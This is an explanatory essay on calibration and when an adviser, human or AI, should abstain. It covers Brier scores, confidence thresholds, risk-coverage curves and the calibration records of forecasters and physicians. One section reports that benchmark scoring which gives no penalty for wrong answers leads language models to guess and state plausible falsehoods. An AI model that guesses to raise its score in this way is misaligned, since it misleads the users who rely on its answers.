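# Human expert calibration as a guide to how often AI should abstain

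## What do calibration and abstention mean, and when does abstaining pay?

Abstention is an adviser's choice to decline a question because the chance of a wrong answer is too high. Suppose someone with a blistering rash on one side of the chest asks a family doctor what it is, then sends a chatbot the same question with a photograph. The doctor and the chatbot can each name a condition or say "I don't know." Naming the wrong condition can lead to the wrong treatment, but declining needlessly withholds an answer the adviser had. An adviser who always declined would make no mistakes but would help no one. How often to decline therefore depends on how well the adviser can judge the chance of being right, and on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with how useful a right one would be.

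### Calibration and resolution

An adviser's confidence is the probability the adviser gives to an answer being right. An adviser is calibrated if this probability matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct. The statistician A. P. Dawid set out a strict version of calibration in 1982, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates it for a weather forecaster. For every probability t, it should rain on about a fraction t of the days for which the forecast was t. A looser test compares only the average forecast with the overall share of rainy days, so a forecaster can pass it even if the forecasts are too high on some days and too low on others.

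Overconfidence means that average confidence is higher than the share of answers that are right. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, compares two models: one is right 70% of the time but always reports 95% confidence, and the other is right only 50% of the time but reports 50%. The first is more accurate but overconfident by 25 points. Ravikumar considers only the second safe to use where a wrong answer does serious harm, because its users know that its answers are as likely to be wrong as right.

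That second model also shows how little calibration guarantees. Suppose it rains in some town on 20 days out of 100. A forecaster who looks up this base rate and announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster announces 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of them, then announces 5% on the other 80, and it rains on 4. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second has resolution, which is how well confidence separates wet days from dry ones or, for someone answering questions, right answers from wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a language model that spread its probability evenly over every possible text would pass their basic calibration check without having learned anything about the language.

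A common way to grade both qualities at once comes from meteorology. Weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to verify their forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau took up the problem, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score in its usual modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

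Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For two forecasts, one of 92% for an event that happened and one of 34% for an event that did not, the sum runs:

- (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064
- (0.34 − 0)² = 0.1156

The average is 0.061. In the town with 20 wet days, the forecaster who always announces the base rate scores 0.16 and the one with resolution scores 0.07, although both are equally well calibrated. A forecaster also gains nothing by exaggerating. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster reports f, the expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p.

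Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to distinguish easy cases from hard ones. If a doctor is reliably right 80% of the time when "95% sure" and 50% of the time when "70% sure", a colleague who has seen the record can adjust for the overconfidence. No such adjustment helps when a doctor is "80% sure" of everything, because the doctor gives easy and hard cases the same rating.

### The penalty sets the threshold

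The simplest rule for abstaining goes back to C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest on classifiers that may decline a case. The rule needs only a scale of points. Let a right answer earn 1, let a wrong answer cost c, and let abstaining earn 0. An adviser whose answer has probability p of being right can expect, from giving it,

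p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

points. This is more than the zero points for abstaining exactly when

p > c/(1 + c)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty for errors gives c = t/(1 − t), so choosing either one determines the other. The table shows, for three thresholds, the points an adviser can expect from answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty c | Answering at 60% | Answering at 80% | Answering at 95% |
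|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly lists the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. The preprint's own formula gives 3, as does the published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

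The penalty for a wrong answer rises steeply as the confidence threshold approaches 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the penalty from 1 to 3, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 9 to 99. Someone who wants an adviser to speak only when 99% sure is treating one mistake as cancelling the benefit of 99 right answers. That may be sensible for questions about a lift's load limit, but hardly for pub quiz questions.

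When wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that most tests of AI systems work this way, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". They argue that developers who select models on such scores end up rewarding hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Students have the same incentive to guess in exams without negative marking. Some examiners have removed it by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did and India's engineering entrance exams have done.

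An examiner can get the same behaviour by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering raises a test-taker's expected score only when they are more than 75% sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, −3 and 0, which is the middle row of the table. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule with each question so that a model can adjust to it. However, the small open models that Moon (2026) tested for *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* barely responded when the stated threshold changed.

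Following the rule requires knowing only whether the probability of being right is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is to answer whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Miscalibration does harm when it moves an estimate across the threshold, so an adviser can be some way off at 97% without changing the decision, while a small error at 78% can change it.

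Chow's rule in this form also assumes that abstaining does no harm. When abstaining does cause harm, as when a patient goes home untreated, the confidence threshold for answering is lower.

### The same threshold gives different rates

An adviser with a confidence threshold declines the questions that fall below it, so the number it declines depends on how confident it is in each answer. Suppose two calibrated advisers face the same 100 medical questions. A physician is 90% confident on 60 of them and 60% confident on the other 40. An AI system is 95% confident on 90 and 50% confident on the other 10. Both apply a threshold of 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points.

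| | Physician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 60 | 90 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers (expected) | 6 | 4.5 |
| Error rate on answered questions | 10% | 5% |
| Points | 36 | 72 |

Coverage is the share of questions that an adviser answers, here 60% for the physician and 90% for the AI. The error rate on answered questions is the share of those answers that are wrong. The physician abstains four times as often as the AI and still makes more mistakes. Neither abstains too often or too rarely, because each declines exactly those questions on which answering would lose points on average.

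Either of them would score lower by copying the other's abstention rate. If the AI abstained on 40 questions, as the physician does, it would withhold 30 more answers, each with a 95% chance of being right. Each of those answers is worth an expected 0.8 points, so the AI's total would fall from 72 to 48. If the physician abstained on only 10 questions, as the AI does, they would answer 30 more at 60% confidence. They would lose an expected 0.6 points on each, and their total would fall from 36 to 18. A human abstention rate is thus a poor target for an AI whose knowledge differs from the human's, even when the human's confidence threshold is a good one.

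The example also shows how poor calibration and poor resolution each lower the score. If the physician had the same knowledge but too much confidence, so that the 40 hard questions felt 80% certain, all 100 would clear the threshold. The physician would get 22 wrong, and the score would drop to 12. A second physician, who knows only that 78 of every 100 answers turn out right and so gives each one 78% confidence, is calibrated but also answers everything and scores 12. If the threshold were 0.8, the second physician would decline all 100 questions, including the 60 that are fairly safe, because without resolution a threshold can only make an adviser answer everything or nothing.

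If an abstention scores t, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, Moon gives the average gain over declining every question as coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t). The physician gains 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.75), or 0.09 per question, and the AI gains 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.75), or 0.18, twice as much. An adviser whose answers are right less often than t would score higher by declining every question.

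### The risk-coverage curve

Moving the threshold up and down traces out everything that an adviser could do with the same knowledge. El-Yaniv and Wiener define the two quantities involved for any classifier that may reject a case. Coverage is the probability that it accepts a case, and risk is its average loss on the cases that it accepts. When every mistake counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, risk is the error rate on answered questions. The risk-coverage curve plots this error rate at each level of coverage. For the two advisers above, each answering the surest questions first, it runs through these points:

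| Coverage | Physician's error rate | AI system's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 5% |
| 80% | 17.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 20% | 5% |
| 100% | 22% | 9.5% |

On a plot of error rate against coverage, the physician's curve is flat at 10% until coverage reaches 60%, then rises to 22% as harder questions are included. The AI's curve stays at 5% until coverage reaches 90%, then rises to 9.5%. The AI's curve is lower throughout, so on these questions the physician can't match the AI's error rate at equal coverage, whatever threshold the physician uses. Real curves can cross, in which case the better adviser depends on how often the user can accept not getting an answer.

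The height of the curve at its right end is the error rate of someone who answers everything. The slope reflects resolution, so the physician who states 78% confidence on every case would have a flat line at 22%. Calibration doesn't change the curve, but it affects where on the curve an adviser ends up. The overconfident physician has the same curve as the calibrated one but answers every case, when the best choice under a penalty of 3 was to answer only 60% of them.

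Users can also pick a point on the curve by setting an error rate instead of a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method in which the user sets a tolerable risk and the classifier rejects as many cases as it must to stay within it with high probability. Setting an error rate can lead to different choices than setting a threshold. A user who accepts a 10% error rate could let the AI answer all 100 questions, since the overall error rate would be 9.5%. But ten of those answers would have only a 50% chance of being right, and each would have an expected loss of one point at a penalty of 3. The overall rate stays within the limit because the other 90 answers are safe, whereas a threshold would exclude these ten because it applies to each question separately.

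The adviser at the left-hand end never errs. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that such a system is easy to build. It needs only a database of known questions and a calculator, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for some common types of classifier, there are cases in which guaranteeing zero errors forces the system to abstain on every input, which leaves it with no coverage.

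Published test results usually give only one data point per system, which is easy to misread. Ravikumar re-scored 2024 results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o1-preview had answered 42.7% correctly and 48.1% wrongly, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had answered 5.7% correctly and 19.3% wrongly and declined the rest. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o1-preview scores higher, at −5.4 points per 100 questions against −13.6. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet scores higher, at −32.9 against −53.5. Fewer than a quarter of its answers were right, but it scores higher because it gave so few. Declining every question would have scored zero, better than either system under both penalties. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a system declines the right questions.

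### Policy refusals and the options short of silence

A chatbot can decline a question for reasons other than doubt. It may refuse to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen whether or not it could answer correctly, much as a doctor refuses to tell a caller about another patient's diagnosis. Changing the penalty for errors should not affect this kind of refusal. Researchers do not always distinguish it from declining out of doubt. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the reason lies in the query (which may be ambiguous or unanswerable), the model's knowledge, or human values. Ravikumar uses one term for declining out of low confidence and another for refusing on policy grounds, and wants capability tests to score only the former. The narrower usage is better for comparisons with human experts,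 because counting both kinds together would make a model with strict safety rules look unsure of its facts.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each of the survey's three grounds has its own "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers can add to make the model abstain more often or subtract to make it abstain less. But adding or subtracting the pattern for one ground also changed how often models abstained on the other two. Developers who adjust a model's safety refusals may therefore also change how often it says "I don't know", and should measure both.

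There are also options between a full answer and silence. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a false trichotomy, and Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a matter of degree, which allows replies such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be…". Four of these intermediate options come up repeatedly.

**Stating a probability.** The doctor can tell the patient there is about a 60% chance that the rash is shingles. The patient can then decide whether that is high enough to act on, and may have a better idea of how much harm a mistake would do. This works only as well as the doctor is calibrated. It can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

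Someone who is unsure can also give a vaguer answer. "Sometime in autumn" is more likely to be right than "September 30", but it tells the listener less. Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that a rash is shingles and 95% sure that it is some viral infection. A correct answer of "shingles" is worth one point to the patient, a correct answer of "a viral infection" is worth half a point, and a wrong answer loses three points. Saying "shingles" then has an expected value of −0.6 points, saying "a viral infection" has about +0.3, and saying nothing has 0, so the vaguer answer is best.

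**Asking a clarifying question.** Sometimes an adviser is unsure because the question is ambiguous. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each made up a different wrong expansion. The letters can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, among other things, and asking where the user had seen them might have shown which meaning was intended. Such a question takes the user a little time and can raise the adviser's confidence above the threshold for answering.

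**Deferral** is abstention that passes the question to another person, test or system. A family doctor defers by sending a swab to a laboratory or a patient to a dermatologist. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes medical software that gives guidance on easy cases and refers difficult ones to a human expert. The benefit to the patient is whatever help the next adviser can provide, minus the delay and the fee. If a good dermatologist is available that afternoon, the doctor or chatbot should hand over some questions that would be worth answering if there were nobody else to ask.

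## How well do forecasters know how likely they are to be right?

A confidence threshold helps only if an adviser's confidence tracks how often they are right. Weather forecasters are the best-calibrated experts on record. They are also among the easiest to check, because they give a probability of rain for the next day and then see whether it rained.

### Rain and temperature

Forecasters rated their own confidence long before they used percentages. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions, each with a rating of how sure he was. Those he thought almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those of normal probability 93.8%, and those he called doubtful 78.7%. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed this and later studies, some with less favorable results. In 1951, eight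 Weather Bureau forecasters in Salt Lake City overestimated the chance of rain over most of the probability scale. The review suggests that they were hedging, since people are more likely to blame a forecaster for unexpected rain than for predicting rain that doesn't come.

The US weather service has given the public percentage chances of rain since 1965, and its forecasts were soon very well calibrated. In forecasts from April 1967 to March 1968, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points for the first forecast period and 5 points for the third.

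Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters can give reliable probabilities (the meteorologists' term for calibrated ones) for both rain and temperature. They found a skill score of about 31% for a sample of the weather service's rain forecasts, meaning that the forecasts' Brier score was about 31% better than that of someone who forecasts the base rate every day. In the town where it rains on 20 days out of 100, the forecaster who always says 20% has a skill score of zero, and the one who separates wet days from dry ones has a skill score of 56%.

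In *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1975) asked two forecasters in Denver and three in Milwaukee for ranges that had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the day's high or low temperature. The 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45.5% of the time in Denver and 53.9% in Milwaukee. The 75% ranges contained it 73.5% and 79.4% of the time. Chance alone could easily produce gaps of this size in Denver, where the two forecasters made only 132 forecasts in total. Most people do far worse at this kind of task. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of true values typically fall outside ranges that should miss only 2%.

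Two other forecasters in each city instead gave the probability that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width, 5°F or 9°F. *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), the first report on that experiment, reports that in Denver these probabilities were considerably too high on average. Each group had only two people, so the difference may come from the individuals. But the Denver forecasters averaged 26 years in the job, and some were evidently still overconfident when the form of question was unfamiliar.

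### The Weather Channel and its rivals

In a later and much larger study, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared 169,163 forecasts from the American television channel's website with what happened at 42 locations. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low forecasts were not. After a same-day forecast of 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Bickel and Kim point to the channel's software as the explanation, although the pattern resembles the old habit of hedging towards rain. Forecasters changed a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the percentages themselves. A program then adjusted the percentages to fit, apparently treating all chances below 30% as much the same.

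Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million forecasts from the Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and CustomWeather. When the Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 84% of the time. The National Weather Service's forecasts were closer to how often it rained, although most of them failed a strict statistical test. With about 250,000 forecasts for each combination of season and number of days ahead, even small gaps are too large to put down to chance. Adding 5 points to the service's next-day forecasts from 40% to 80% would have brought them closer to the actual frequency of rain. Part of that error arose because the service forecast only in steps of 10 points. CustomWeather forecast in steps of 1 point, and in most cases rain was more frequent with each extra point.

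The table gives skill scores for October to March, when forecasts were generally most skilful. CustomWeather's scores are not strictly comparable with the others because it forecast rain over 24 hours instead of 12.

| Days ahead | National Weather Service | Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| 6 | – | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| 8 | – | −4.1% | −12.4% |

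Over the first six days, skill fell mainly because resolution fell, while calibration hardly changed. Forecasters can therefore stay calibrated as a question gets harder if they move their forecasts closer to the base rate when they know less.

The Weather Channel's forecasts for eight days ahead were poorly calibrated. In the 2004–06 data, the channel gave a 60% chance of rain in 4,082 of 16,815 forecasts, more often than any other figure, although it rained on only about 21% of days. A constant forecast of 21% would have scored better. These forecasts were raw computer output, which the channel's meteorologists rarely changed beyond six days ahead, so the meteorologists seem to have added a good deal of skill at shorter range.

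The channel also gave a 50% chance of rain only 95 times at eight days ahead. Bickel and colleagues report that it avoided 50% on purpose because it believed viewers would think the forecaster had no idea. But where it rains on about one day in five, a forecaster who had no idea would say about 20%, so a 50% chance is a strong warning of rain.

### Bridge players and political experts

Experts outside meteorology can also be well calibrated. In a 1987 study, Gideon Keren asked bridge players to estimate the chance that the side that had won the bidding would make its contract. Expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Like rain forecasters, bridge players learn the outcome quickly, and serious players see thousands of contracts.

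This skill may not extend beyond the work through which people developed it. Keren also reported that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on questions of general knowledge. People with a professional interest in judging evidence can also be overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that 40 members of the armed forces studying at the US Defense Intelligence School were substantially overconfident when they answered questions such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970.

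Political experts forecast poorly even on their own subject. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the questions had three possible outcomes: no change, more of something or less of it. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. On average they did little or no better than someone who gave all three outcomes an equal chance, and they did worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Experts on a region were hardly better at forecasting events there than well-read experts on other regions.

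Forecasters were better calibrated in Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, which he led with Barbara Mellers and others. The project competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore et al., 2017) found that over three years the volunteers' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

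The project randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. About an hour of training in probability improved Brier scores by roughly 10%, and working in teams helped as well. Each year the organisers moved the best 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters", who mostly kept their lead the following year, which luck alone would not explain.

Training and selection do not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Tetlock's experts often had to look years ahead, while most tournament questions closed within months. The volunteers could also choose which questions to answer, so some may have abstained on the ones they found hardest.

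### What makes a forecaster well calibrated?

Forecasters with good records tend to get fast, clear feedback, see many similar cases, and work under scoring that rewards honest probabilities. Because these conditions usually occur together, field studies can't show which matters most. Of the three, experiments have tested feedback most directly.

In a 1958 experiment by Adams and Adams, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and said how confident they were. They judged 156 pairs in each of five sessions. After each session, 14 participants saw how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Thirteen of them were better calibrated on the last day than on the first, and the group's average error fell by 48%. Six others saw only a tally of their responses, without learning which were right, and their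 average error rose by 36%.

Feedback of this kind does not make people more knowledgeable. In another experiment described in the same review, Oskamp (1962) had undergraduates judge from personality-test results whether hospital patients were there for psychiatric or medical reasons. Students who received calibration training lowered their average confidence from 78% to 74%, but their accuracy stayed at 68%, so they were still overconfident.

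The evidence that feedback helps is weaker for working forecasters, because weather offices don't withhold outcomes from some of their staff to test its effect. Allan Murphy and Harald Daan came closest to such a test with an experiment at Zierikzee in the Netherlands, reported in 1984. The forecasters tended to overstate probabilities in the first year and improved in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. But by then they had also had a year's practice, and there was no comparison group.

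Fast feedback alone does not ensure good calibration. The Weather Channel could have compared its forecasts with the weather every day, yet it avoided giving 50% as a probability in 2004–06 and was still doing so in 2008–10. Someone has to collect the outcomes, compare them with the stated probabilities and change the forecasts. Physicians often don't learn the outcomes, because a patient who was misdiagnosed may go elsewhere.

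Experiments also support the idea that practice helps most on similar cases. In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training worked, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training. An earlier experiment by Adams and Adams had more encouraging results. Eight people trained on varied tasks, from judging dots to lifting weights blindfolded, were then better calibrated on word pairs than eight untrained people.

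Even within one kind of task, good average calibration can hide errors on hard and easy cases. In a 1960 experiment, listeners identified words through noise and checked their own calibration after each of 12 practice tests. They appeared well calibrated overall, but only because their overconfidence on hard words cancelled out their underconfidence on easy ones. An adviser with the same bias who answered only above a set confidence level would answer too many hard questions and decline too many easy ones.

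The cases also need to be separate from one another, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show mathematically in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*. Suppose an analyst gives a 70% chance to each of 20 political events that all depend on the same election. If all 20 happen when one side wins and none happen when the other does, the analyst's record at 70% will be either 100% or 0%, however sensible the forecasts were. The problem disappears if the analyst learns each outcome before making the next forecast, because the first outcome reveals who won and later forecasts can reflect that. Kadane and Lichtenstein proved that forecasters who know all previous outcomes should always expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, forecasters should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent. The theorem concerns what coherent forecasters should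 expect of themselves, and real forecasters may still turn out to be poorly calibrated. But it does suggest that a political expert's poor record over a few linked events is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the same record over hundreds of separate rain forecasts.

The case for scoring rests more on theory. Everyone in the Good Judgment Project was scored with the Brier score, which rewards honest probabilities, so the tournament can't show how they would have done without it. Other rewards do seem to distort forecasts. The Weather Channel avoided 50% because of how it would look, and Tetlock found that the experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident. The second finding is only a correlation, so appearing on television may make experts bolder, or producers may prefer bold experts.

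### A probability in place of "I don't know"

Forecasters seldom decline a question, because a probability near the base rate usually does the work of "I don't know". It leaves listeners who already know the base rate exactly where they would have been without a forecast. The Brier score treats it in the same way. Let b be the base rate and p the chance that a calibrated forecaster gives to rain today. Stating p has an expected score of p(1 − p), while falling back on the base rate has an expected score of

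p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b² = p(1 − p) + (p − b)²

Lower scores are better. A calibrated forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p but reports the base rate b raises their score by (p − b)² on average. With a base rate of 20%, the increase is 0.36 if they believe the chance is 80%, but only 0.0025 if they believe it is 25%. As forecasters know less, their estimates approach the base rate and the benefit of reporting them shrinks to zero, but it never becomes negative. A calibrated forecaster therefore needs no confidence threshold for giving an estimate. Someone who has to say "rain" or "no rain" does need one, because a wrong answer carries the full penalty however unsure they were.

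This works only if forecasters recognise when they know too little to make a forecast. The Weather Channel's eight-day-ahead forecasts were worse than no forecast because they gave a 60% chance of rain when the channel knew almost nothing about whether it would rain.

A blank forecast can be ambiguous. The National Weather Service did not display a 0% chance of rain and seldom displayed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues read a blank for the next three days as no chance of rain. For the fourth day, the service often posted no figure (almost 97% of the time in the western region), so the researchers excluded all its fourth-day forecasts from their analysis instead of reading those blanks as dry weather. Visitors to the website saw the same blank in both cases, so a base-rate forecast would have been clearer.

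An adviser can use the base rate in this way only if there is one. For rain, forecasters can calculate it from decades of records. For a political event, they must first choose a group of comparable cases, such as past elections in which a governing party was this far behind. The Good Judgment Project's training taught volunteers to do that. Many questions that people ask a chatbot, such as what an obscure abbreviation stands for, have no useful base rate because there is no list of possible answers to divide the probability among.

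The listener must also be able to use a numerical probability. Bickel and colleagues note that a family planning a picnic may treat a 70% and an 84% chance of rain alike, while an electricity company might plan differently for each. Given the number, each can apply its own threshold.

Some listeners need a yes or no answer. A hiker who asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat must either eat it or leave it. If the hiker understands the danger, "about an 80% chance that it's edible" is a good reason to leave it. But a hiker who hears 80% as "probably fine" may eat it, and an app that can display only "safe" or "not safe" can't show the number. In those cases the adviser has to apply the threshold for calling the mushroom safe. If the probability is below that threshold, the adviser should decline to answer or send the hiker to someone who knows mushrooms better.

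## How well do physicians know when a diagnosis is wrong?

Physicians are usually more confident in their right diagnoses than in their wrong ones, but the difference is often too small to show which diagnoses need checking. A physician who feels sure may go straight to treatment instead of ordering a test or asking a colleague. Few physicians get feedback as promptly as weather forecasters do, and physicians rarely have to state their confidence as a number.

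### Easier and harder cases

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues asked 118 general internists across the United States to diagnose four written cases online, two easier and two harder. For each case, the physicians received the patient's history, then the physical examination findings, then general test results and finally the results of a definitive test. After each stage they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

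If a rating of 7 means a 70% chance of being right, the physicians were overconfident by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. But Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* that ratings can measure calibration only if the scale refers to the probability of being right. The physicians may not all have read this scale that way. However they read it, it is a problem that their confidence dropped only slightly on the harder cases, where they were right much less often.

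The table shows how a cut-off would have affected 100 easier and 100 harder cases if every physician had given the average rating for each kind.

| Lowest rating at which the physician answers | Cases answered | Wrong diagnoses held back | Right diagnoses held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | All 200 | 0 of 139 | 0 of 61 |
| 7 | The 100 easier ones | 94 of 139 | 6 of 61 |
| 7.5 | None | 139 of 139 | 61 of 61 |

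A cut-off separates the easier cases from the harder ones only if it falls between 6.4 and 7.2, and 45% of the remaining answers are still wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per error, a physician who treated the ratings as probabilities would use a threshold of 0.5, answer every case and lose 78 points. Answering only the easier cases would have gained 10 points. Because individual ratings varied around the averages, a real cut-off of 7 would have let through some harder cases and excluded some easier ones.

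Before seeing the definitive results, the physicians also said what further help they wanted. Those with more confidence asked for fewer tests. Physicians asked for more reference material on harder cases, but Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* notes that they did not ask for more second opinions or referrals.

### Who would have asked for help?

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) measured deferral more directly in an earlier experiment. The participants were 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 experienced internists on the faculty of three academic medical centres. Each person diagnosed nine difficult cases from a set of 36. A response counted as right if the person's list included the true diagnosis. The researchers measured confidence by asking how likely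 the person would be to seek help with the case.

*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports that confidence and correctness agreed in 68% of cases, meaning that someone was either right and would not have sought help, or wrong and would have. Combining the percentages in the two reports gives a fuller picture of each group. The students' accuracy can be calculated from the overall figure of 40%.

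| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confidence and correctness agreed | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Cases in which they would not have sought help | 15% | 37% | 40% |
| Error rate on those cases | 37% | 41% | 32% |
| Wrong diagnoses for which they would have sought help | 93% | 73% | 74% |
| Right diagnoses for which they would have sought help | 63% | 50% | 46% |

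Faculty would have sought help with about three quarters of their wrong diagnoses, but also with nearly half of their right ones. When they felt they didn't need help, they were wrong about a third of the time. If a right diagnosis scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and seeking help scored zero, they would have gained 14 points per 100 cases, compared with zero if they had answered every case. If a wrong diagnosis lost 3 points instead, they would have lost 12 points per 100 cases and would have done better by seeking help every time.

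The students' high rate of agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the cases were too hard for most of them and they knew it. A student who asked for help with every case would have scored 74% agreement without judging any case individually. Friedman and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect. Kappa was 0.349 for students, 0.285 for faculty and 0.227 for residents, so all three groups had some resolution but not much.

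Students, residents and faculty all doubted right diagnoses more often than they trusted wrong ones. Overconfidence accounted for 41% of the residents' mismatches between confidence and correctness, 36% of the faculty's and 25% of the students'. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that needless doubt can harm patients too, because the advice a doctor receives may lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

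These students recognised their limits, but other inexperienced people do not always do so. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, participants matched pictures of skin conditions to biopsy-supported diagnoses. Medical students were the least accurate and most overconfident group.

### Real patients

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted 2009) reports a study in which doctors at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability that their patients had pneumonia. When they put the chance at 90%, only 20% of the patients had the disease, according to Dawson's 1995 review of such studies, *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*. Yet the doctors were sensitive to how much each symptom raised or lowered the chance of pneumonia, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly.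 Much of the error was therefore that their estimates were too high overall.

What Dawson calls anticipated regret may be one reason for such high estimates. A doctor who dreads missing a case of pneumonia may report a higher probability of it. It would be sounder to report an honest estimate and lower the probability at which they order an X-ray. The patient gets the X-ray either way, but a colleague who reads "90% pneumonia" in the notes may treat the diagnosis as nearly settled.

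Dawson's review also covers judgements on which doctors did much better. It measures resolution by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| What doctors estimated | ROC area | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Strep throat in adults | 0.67 | Average estimate 62%, actual rate 8% |
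| Pneumonia in outpatients (a later study) | 0.73 | Poor |
| Survival of seriously ill patients over 2 and 6 months | 0.78 | Tended to overestimate deaths |
| Heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain | 0.87 | Good, but too high between 30% and 70% |
| Death in hospital of intensive care patients | 0.83–0.90 | Variable |

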